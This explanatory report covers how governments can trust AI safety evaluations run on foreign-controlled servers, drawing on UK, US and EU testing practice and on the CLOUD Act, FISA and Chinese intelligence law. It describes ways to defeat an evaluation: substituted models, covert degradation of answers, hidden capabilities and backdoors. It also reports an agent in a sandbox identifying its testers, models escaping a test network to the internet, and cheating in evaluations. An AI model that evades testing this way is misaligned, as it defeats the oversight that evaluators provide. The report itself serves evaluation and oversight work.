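# Trusting AI safety evaluations run on infrastructure controlled by another nation

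## Who controls what when a model is tested abroad

In a safety evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model a structured set of questions or tasks, scores the answers, and judges from the scores whether the model could, for example, help someone make a pathogen or break into a company's network. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly cite tests by outsiders as evidence that a model is safe to release. Governments also want results of their own, but most have neither a leading model nor the machines to run one. Researchers at the University of Oxford found AI data centres in only 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. A government that wants to test a powerful model will therefore often have to use computers that someone else owns and that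 are subject to another state's laws.

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it and keep it for good, so companies that sell access to their best models rarely hand over the weights. Instead, they offer API access, where the customer sends text over a network to the company's machines, which run the model and send back an answer.

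*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sorted access by depth, and later work on evaluations has kept its terms. With black-box access, an evaluator can question the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written-out reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gives each candidate next word. White-box access covers everything, including the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to an answer and the ability to train the model further. Depth matters because a poor answer about how to culture a virus could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it is withholding it. Black-box access is still the norm, however, and the time allowed can be short. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's testing body) and the private evaluator Apollo had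 less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Three cryptographic tools appear in nearly every proposal for improvement. Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read them. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing even one number in a model's weights changes the hash. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since. All three have limits. An ordinary processor has to decrypt data before it can compute with them, and at that moment the machine's owner can read them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, judged them far from ready for modern language models. A matching hash identifies a file but doesn't show that the file produced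 the test answers.

### Five parties, several states

Suppose country A has written 400 secret questions about biosecurity and wants to know how a new model answers them. A company in country B owns the model, which runs in a data centre in country C on chips that another company in B designed.

Five parties are involved in that test. Country A is the relying government, which wants to trust the result but controls none of the machines. The developer, in Country B, owns the weights and decides who may use them and on what terms. The operator runs the data centre, and its staff can touch the servers, restart them and replace their parts. Country C is the host state, whose police can enter the building and whose courts can give the operator orders. The hardware vendor designed the chips and holds the secret keys used to prove they are genuine. One company may fill two of these roles, as when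 a developer runs its own data centres.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes between the country where the computing hardware is located, the home country of the company that owns the data centre, and the home country of the company that supplies the chips. These can be three different countries. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, according to *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* (The Standard, March 2026). The chip designer is American. The operator, Aolani Cloud, is a Southeast Asian firm with a holding structure in the Cayman Islands, according to Tom's Hardware. A government that wanted to test a model on that cluster would have to work out which of these parties could interfere with the test, and who could order them to.

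The ByteDance plan is not an isolated case. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the researchers used as a rough proxy for computing power. Among projects with a reported AI use, the US share of value was 56%. These are first estimates from public sources. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. Still, the figures show fairly clearly that a foreign company can control a data centre on a country's own soil.

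A state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. So C can claim jurisdiction over the data centre because it is in C, and the operator's home state can claim it too. Richardson and colleagues caution that a claim does not by itself give a state control. Whether a state can compel an operator to hand over data or stop a job depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

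### What the foreign side can do

Reading the test questions is the easiest thing for a server's operator to do, because the operator can keep a copy of every question the server answers. When the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it required customers to let it retain their data for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company uses the records to study and stop jailbreaks, the tricks that get round a model's safeguards. That purpose is reasonable, but the rule conflicted with the terms of ARC Prize, a foundation that sets abstract reasoning puzzles and requires every provider to retain nothing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that ARC Prize therefore declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5.

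Country A would have good reason to keep its test questions secret. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge. A developer who has seen the questions can also "teach to the test", producing a model that passes but defeating the test's purpose.

The foreign side can also serve a different model under the same name, or change the answers before they reach the tester. Fable 5 launched with a disclosed form of substitution. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), automated filters screened each prompt and sent certain requests about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The API refused these requests unless the tester had chosen to have Opus 4.8 answer them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch appeared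 in a separate log but not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had measured.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI met refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and at 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Neither score measures Fable 5's own knowledge. Country A's 400 questions would have been on the filtered topics.

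In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic described hidden safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models. Instead of refusing or switching models, the system would make its answers less useful by altering the prompt, shifting the network's internal numbers as it ran, or lightly retraining the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon decided to make the safeguards visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". The case did not involve a government test, but it shows that a provider can degrade answers on chosen topics with no notice in the response. A developer could use the same methods to hide a capability from country A.

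Hiding a capability works best when the developer knows who is testing the model, and it usually does. Requests come from an account with a payment record, and 400 expert questions about pathogens do not look like ordinary traffic. Developers already vary the product by customer for reasons they state openly. For example, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but the public gets Fable 5, which is heavily safeguarded, while a small group of approved organisations gets Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. Unlike substituting a different model, recognising the tester can make results unrepresentative even when the weights are genuine. A model's behaviour may also change with its surroundings, which Tlaie and Farrell consider a particular weakness of black-box testing.

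Finally, country B can stop the test. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cited a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, so a foreign ministry in the middle of testing it would have had to wait almost three weeks. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*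 (2026) reported that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

A developer can withhold a model without being ordered to. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed a Financial Times story that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, although comparable US organisations had it. Anthropic has not publicly explained why. Days earlier, the institute had tested a new OpenAI model before its release, so this may be a single decision rather than a policy, but the institute depended on the developer's consent either way.

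### The evaluator as a threat

Developers have their own reason for distrust, because an evaluator with enough access could steal the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that deeper access creates more openings for tampering, reverse engineering and theft of the weights unless safeguards are in place. Even with grey-box access, an evaluator can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. Developers also have to worry about A's computer security, even if they trust its motives. Tlaie and Farrell grade the threats to remote evaluations from hobby hackers up to well-funded state campaigns. At the top of their scale is a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the evaluator's systems to steal weights or manipulate the test.

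Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, where the weights can stay. They consider this unfeasible across borders for now, because states may see foreign evaluators at sensitive sites as an intrusion on their sovereignty and a cover for espionage. Remote testing therefore has to protect both the evaluator's questions and the developer's weights. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the weights.

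### Five questions for any remedy

From these dangers follow five things that country A needs to know before it relies on a score.

1. Was it the right model? A hash or a signature can show that nobody has tampered with a file, but A also needs evidence that this file did the answering.
2. Was it the right test? All 400 questions have to reach the model as A wrote them, with no hidden instruction added and no setting turned down.
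3. Is the result unaltered? Someone could edit the answers, or the score, after the model has finished.
4. Who else saw the material? This covers the questions, which A wants to use again, and the weights, which the developer wants to keep.
5. Is the tested model the one that the developer later deploys? In August 2026 Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. A score from June would no longer have described the product.

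The list omits loss of access because evidence can't prevent it. B can refuse to permit the next test even if evidence has made the finished one believable.

### Three ways for country A to run its test

Calling the developer's API is the cheapest arrangement, because A needs no chips of its own. A sends 400 test questions to a server and collects the answers, and the weights stay where they are. But on each of the five questions, A has little to rely on beyond the developer's word. Signed answers would help only a little, because they would rule out tampering between the server and A but would not show what happened inside the server.

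A more ambitious option is to use a sealed machine abroad. The developer and A each send encrypted data to a machine in C: the developer sends its weights, and A sends its questions. The machine's chips are meant to keep the operator from reading or changing the work, and they sign a statement of which software they have loaded, which is called attestation. Only the agreed result comes out. If everything works, the test is double-blind, and A no longer has to take the developer's or the operator's word. But A still has to trust the chip company in B, whose keys are used to verify the signed statement, and trust that nobody in C has opened the case and tampered with the hardware. This may not be much of an improvement for a government that is mainly worried about B.

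Running the weights in A shifts the risk from A to the developer. A's own staff load the questions, watch the run and keep the records, so nobody in B or C needs to see the questions or can shut off the service partway through. But A then holds a file that it could copy and use indefinitely. Few owners of closed models are likely to agree to this, so the arrangement mostly suits models whose weights are already public. A also needs enough chips, which it will probably buy from B.

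Even then, the question about deployment remains open, because customers use the weights together with the filters around them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, and the filters determine whether a biology question gets a full answer, a refusal or a reply from a weaker model. A can find out in its own building what the weights are capable of, but it would have to check separately what the company in B serves to A's citizens under the same name a month later.

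## How governments test foreign models now

Britain tests American models by asking the companies for access. The United States downloads Chinese models whose weights are public and runs them on its own servers. The European Union has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026. These arrangements differ in which of the five listed questions they do well on, and in each, the developer or its home state can still limit what the tester gets.

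### Britain asks for access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These agreements can give AISI more than a paying customer gets. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

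Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested its hacking skills. The main exercise was The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, completed 22 steps on average, and was the first model to finish. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and expected a higher cap to produce better results. AISI did not state what kind of access Anthropic had given it or whose machines ran the model, so a government in a third country could not judge either point from the published account.

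By December AISI had a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November. The model broke in on all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so on all 11 runs that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A setup error had given the models more starting access than AISI intended.

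The median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. With runs this long, an evaluator that has only four days of access must run many attempts in parallel, and it probably needs the developer to provide the capacity.

A statement from OpenAI (2026) gives a better idea of who controls what. It concerns an earlier round of AISI tests in which some models went beyond the test network and reached the open internet. AISI ran the simulated networks, wrote the instructions, chose to allow internet access and monitored the traffic. The filters that normally block hacking requests were off. OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards, which suggests that the developer decides whether to grant an evaluator's request. GPT-5.6 Sol is a closed model, so it presumably ran on machines that OpenAI or one of its cloud suppliers controlled.

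This division of control makes a success much easier to trust than a failure. When a model takes over a network on AISI's machines, AISI's own records show it, whatever the developer says. The model may have cheated, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, but it can check the same records for that. A failure is more ambiguous. The most likely reason GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy is that it wasn't good enough. But a filter left on could have produced the same result, and to rule that out AISI would have to rely largely on the developer's account of the configuration.

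So AISI can establish that some model behind the connection has at least the skill it observed, but it has to rely on the developer to say which model that was. It also can't be sure that the model received what AISI sent. Sometimes the developer supplies the questions, as OpenAI did with the malicious requests for AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tests are also hard to keep secret from the developer. If OpenAI kept a record of the model's commands and the replies it read, it could reconstruct much of the network that AISI had spent five months building.

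AISI also didn't intend these scores to describe the public product. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explicitly warns that the cyber safeguards were off and that the results do not reflect performance with them on. The tests measure what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. That is probably the right thing to measure before a release, but it leaves open the question about the deployed model.

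A model may also work out for itself who is testing it. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed-off environment on the institute's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred one human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Even an honest developer therefore can't guarantee that a model will behave the same way in a test as it does with customers.

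### The United States runs Chinese weights at home

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its evaluations of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi use the name CAISI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI has not needed permission to evaluate most of them, because the developers publish the weights.

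The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) first evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025, comparing three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on that model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were given.

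CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the clearest account of the method. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, from the sharing platform Hugging Face. It ran the model on its own cloud-based servers with Nvidia chips, using the settings Z.ai recommended and without using Z.ai's API. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced two benchmark results that Z.ai had published. This check matters because a tester can easily make a model look worse than it is. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics benchmarks without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

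Home testing can also expose flattering claims. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and had committed itself to the overall set in advance. Two of the nine were not public: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and a restricted set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. The American models' lead was much wider on those two than on well-known public tests:

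| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI used a method from exam design to turn the results of nine benchmarks into its "eight months" figure. The method assumes that model *i* has an ability θᵢ, that task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of right and wrong answers, then compares the model with earlier American ones of similar ability. On the published scale, every 200 additional points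 roughly triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high.

The gap on private tests could mean that DeepSeek's training data contained public test questions, or that the company is better at the skills that popular benchmarks measure. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. CAISI could at least use its private questions without showing them to DeepSeek. It had less protection when it tested the American models, because it reached those through cloud APIs, which gave the American companies an opportunity to see PortBench that the Chinese companies did not have.

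Running the weights at home therefore answers four of the five questions well. CAISI knows which file it loaded, which test questions it asked and what came out, and the developer saw none of it. The remaining weak point is cloud servers. If CAISI rents them, their owner is probably American, which would be a minor concern in Washington. For a government elsewhere that relies on the results, renting might again involve a foreign operator in the test.

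A home test can also separate the model from the service around it. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2–3% for the American models. The weights ran locally, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused this. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that the developer therefore seems to have trained the behaviour into the model.

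The same separation is the method's main weakness, because most people use the developer's service. CAISI warned that tests through the developers' APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.2 at two levels of numerical precision, so CAISI had to infer which to run. It chose the compressed version because that "seems to be" what Z.ai serves to its users. Holding the weights also doesn't reveal everything the developer put into them. CAISI's current mandate includes looking for backdoors, hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, but a tester who never enters the trigger will see a normal model.

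### When the weights are not available

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, shows how much a government's tests on its own infrastructure depend on having the model's weights. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment on 23 July. They ran only some of their cyber tests, "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not describe. The estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models.

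Even so, the results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) are fairly clear. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed it once in 10 attempts. On the 41-task benchmark, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so on about 20 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. AISI planned to test the model on the same basis as other open models once its weights were out, and Moonshot later published them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

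Other models may never reach that stage. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched its flagship Qwen4-Max, and the company has not released the weights. To test it, CAISI would have to send its questions to a service Alibaba controls, probably under Chinese jurisdiction, or negotiate access as AISI does with OpenAI. CAISI would then be in the position of country A, whose 400 biosecurity questions are on somebody else's server.

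Chinese policy may push more testing in that direction. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not using one through a website, an app or an API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

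GLM-5.2 and other published models should therefore stay available for governments to test at home. For a restricted closed model, a foreign government could still send questions to a server in China, the arrangement that gives a tester the least assurance, but the developer would probably need Beijing's approval to load the weights onto a sealed machine in another country. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, so the effect of the rules depends largely on which models are on the final list.

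Chinese developers have grounds to question CAISI's neutrality. When NIST announced the first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's mandate now includes working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A developer could also object that it cannot inspect PortBench, and that CAISI measured the closed American models with their filters off, although the public can't use them that way.

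These complaints have some merit, but they apply less to the public benchmarks, which anyone with enough chips, including in China, can rerun on the same weights. Repeating CAISI's tests on GPT-5.5 with its filters off would require OpenAI's cooperation.

### Why two countries get different scores

Several governments have tested the same models together. Their institutes belong to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. For its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes chose Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published. In a later exercise led by Singapore, institutes tested two models in ten languages and found safeguards slightly weaker outside English. A third exercise, which AISI described in July 2025, covered AI agents and the risks of leaked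 personal data, fraud and cyberattacks. The purpose was mainly to improve testing methods. Choosing models with public weights avoids most of the access problems of testing a closed foreign model.

The national tests of 2026 better show how much results can differ. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. About two weeks later, CAISI and AISI jointly scored it at 24% on the same benchmark. The difference is small, and differences in test settings may explain it. CAISI says its scores on another benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the prompt, the token limit and the software that lets the model use tools.

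Larger disagreements can come from measuring different things. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. AISI found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both could easily be right, because the American figure combines five fields, from mathematics to programming, while the British one covers only cyber skills.

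Differences in test settings make foul play harder to detect. Suppose country A tests a published model at home, then sends the same questions to the developer's API and gets a score three points lower. The developer may be serving a weakened model, or A may have set a different token limit. Statistical tests for a substituted model can help, but only if A first knows how much scores vary when the model is unchanged. The network has published a list of key practices for evaluations, and the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters in April that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Common settings would make these countries' results easier to compare, but Canada still couldn't use them to check whether OpenAI had given AISI the right model.

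### The European Union can demand access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can perform a wide range of tasks. The office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the documents it has requested are not enough. It may also investigate the most powerful models for risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

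The Commission may request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights. Its broad wording could perhaps cover them, but a provider would have strong reasons to argue that narrower access was enough. A request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

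The power took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to providers outside the EU if they put their models on the EU market, so a company with servers in Virginia or Hangzhou must still comply. Article 92 leaves the detailed arrangements to implementing acts, the Commission's secondary rules. Because the power is so new, the text of the law is a better guide to it than practice.

A regulator that can compel a test doesn't need the company's consent, but the answers from a remote server are no easier to check. If the AI Office tests through an API, it knows no more than AISI about which weights produced the answers, and the provider can still see the questions. Source code would help it understand the filters and the system around the model, if the code it receives is the code that actually runs. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to be honest, but the Commission can punish only deception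 it detects.

The European power is strongest on the question about deployment, because the AI Office can ask for the model as European customers get it, with the filters on, and repeat the test after an update. But its testing may come late. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, whereas AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

A demand for more than API access could also conflict with another country's law. If the AI Office wanted to run a closed Chinese model on a machine in Europe, and China had put that model on its final control list, the developer might need an export licence to comply. The developer could instead offer an API, which the Chinese draft does not restrict. The AI Office would then have to decide whether answers from a server in China were enough.

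## Laws that reach into foreign data centres, and legal shields against them

A government can often get data from a foreign data centre by ordering a company under its jurisdiction to hand them over. Its power to compel access therefore usually depends on its jurisdiction over the company rather than the location of the servers. The leading case began in 2013, when American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug inquiry. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin and argued that the warrant did not extend to Ireland. A federal appeals court agreed in 2016. In March 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled, Congress settled the point against Microsoft by passing the CLOUD Act (the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act).

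If country A moves its test from country B to a data centre in country C, B's courts can still reach it as long as a company from B runs the servers. The harm depends on what a court or agency can order. An order to disclose could expose A's questions, the logs (the stored record of prompts, answers and account activity) or the developer's weights. An order to alter something could make the score false, which is much worse for a government about to rely on it.

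### The CLOUD Act

The central rule, § 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires a company that provides communication or "remote computing" services to preserve, back up or disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. Remote computing means storing or processing data for the public, which covers cloud operators and probably also a developer that sells API access. A foreign provider can receive an order if it does enough business in the United States for American courts to claim jurisdiction over it.

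Investigators still need a legal basis for each demand, and § 2703, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets out what they must show. With a warrant, which requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, they can read a customer's files without telling the customer. The statute also lets them use a subpoena, or a court order based on "specific and articulable facts", if they notify the customer, although they can delay the notice. Since an appeals court ruling in 2010, they have generally sought warrants for contents. Account details, such as a customer's name, session times and means of payment, are easier to get because they require only a subpoena and no notice. It would therefore be easier for an American prosecutor to learn that A's health ministry had spent a weekend testing a model than to learn what the ministry had asked it.

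Deleting the logs quickly gives only partial protection, because investigators can require a provider to preserve what it has for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek an order. The rule for remote computing applies to material that a provider holds "solely" for storage or processing and has no authority to read for other purposes, so a developer that keeps prompts for 30 days to study jailbreaks, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, arguably falls outside it. The prompts would still not be safe, since a prosecutor could try an ordinary subpoena, which is easier to get than a warrant.

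Whether the Act covers weights depends on who holds them. If the developer rents servers, the operator holds the weights as a customer's data, and an order to the operator could probably reach them. If the developer runs its own data centre, the weights are its property, and investigators would use a normal search warrant or subpoena against the developer.

A provider can object only on narrow grounds. It has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or modify an order for contents. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The court then weighs, among other things, the interests of both governments, the penalties the provider would face abroad and the importance of the data to the investigation. While the court decides, the provider must normally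 preserve the data but need not hand them over.

To qualify, a government needs an executive agreement with the United States. Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, notes that only Britain and Australia have one and that talks with the EU and Canada have stalled. If A is Britain, the developer can use this procedure and may tell the British authorities about the order even if a court has ordered secrecy. If A is France or Kenya, neither benefit applies. The provider can still ask the court to respect foreign law under older judge-made rules, but the outcome is harder to predict.

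The Act covers preserving, backing up and disclosing data. Nothing in it lets a prosecutor order an operator to change a model's answers. American authorities have tried to compel technical changes under other laws. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software to weaken the lock on a dead attacker's iPhone, but it dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. An order to falsify a test result would go much further than the Apple order, which was meant to extract data.

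### Section 702 of FISA

The CLOUD Act serves criminal investigations, and testing a model is not a crime. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a more likely route to A's questions because it doesn't require a suspected offence. It lets US intelligence agencies compel American communications and cloud companies to help them collect the communications of non-Americans whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad. The purpose must be to obtain foreign intelligence, which FISA defines to include information about a foreign power that bears on US defence or foreign affairs. A list of what another government fears about engineered pathogens could easily meet that definition.

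Once a year the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves certifications that set the scope of collection. The agencies then choose individual targets without a judge's approval and send directives to companies. Under the statute, a company must provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection and keep the collection secret. It can challenge a directive before the same court, but A would not normally find out. In April 2024 Congress extended the law to most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, so an operator that only houses other companies' servers may now receive a directive.

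The Section 702 authority has formally lapsed, but collection has continued. U.S. Congress' *To amend the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 April to 12 June 2026, and a further extension failed amid opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, explains that the court had approved a one-year certification in March and that the law lets collection run until a certification expires. Companies must therefore keep complying until about March 2027, even if Congress does nothing.

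In November the heads of US intelligence, the CIA and the Justice Department asked Congress to restore the law. Much of the debate is about whether to make agents get a warrant before searching the collected material for Americans' communications, a reform that would not protect a foreign ministry.

Section 702 therefore reaches A's questions and the answers it receives, and probably the logs. Its reach over weights is less clear. The agencies may not target Americans, including American companies, so they may not use it to collect a US developer's weights. A French developer that stores its weights with an American cloud company has less protection, although whether a file of weights counts as a communication is debatable. The statute would be difficult to read as permission to alter results by serving A a different model, because it requires companies to help with collection and to interfere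 as little as possible with the target's service.

### China's intelligence and data laws

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is shorter and much less specific. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Articles 16 and 17 let their officers, with the necessary approval, enter restricted premises, read and take files, and requisition communications equipment and buildings. Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days or face criminal charges. The law has no equivalent of the CLOUD Act's 14-day window for challenging a demand in court.

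The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a more conventional power in Article 35, which requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures", but these are internal to the state. The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, so it covers questions, logs and weights without the arguments over definitions that arise in American law.

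Lawyers disagree about how far these powers extend. In 2018 the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, acting for the equipment maker Huawei, told the US telecoms regulator that Chinese law did not let the authorities force Huawei to plant backdoors, and that the intelligence law did not cover its foreign subsidiaries. A year later the Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded that the law could apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Even if Zhong Lun was right about subsidiaries, Chinese intelligence could ask the parent company in Beijing, which may itself be able to retrieve the data from a Malaysian data centre.

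The Chinese law doesn't mention ordering an operator to alter a test, but the duty to "support, assist and cooperate" is not limited to disclosure, and an operator that received such a request would have little legal ground to refuse. There is no well-documented case of a falsified AI evaluation. A government testing a model on Chinese-controlled machines should probably still treat alteration as legally possible, whereas officials who ordered it under the CLOUD Act or section 702 would be exceeding the law.

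Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Serious violations carry fines of up to 5 million yuan. Suppose the EU's AI Office suspected that a developer in Hangzhou had served it a weakened model and demanded the server logs. If the AI Office counts as a law enforcement body, the developer would need the Chinese government's permission to comply.

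### Washington's defence of the CLOUD Act

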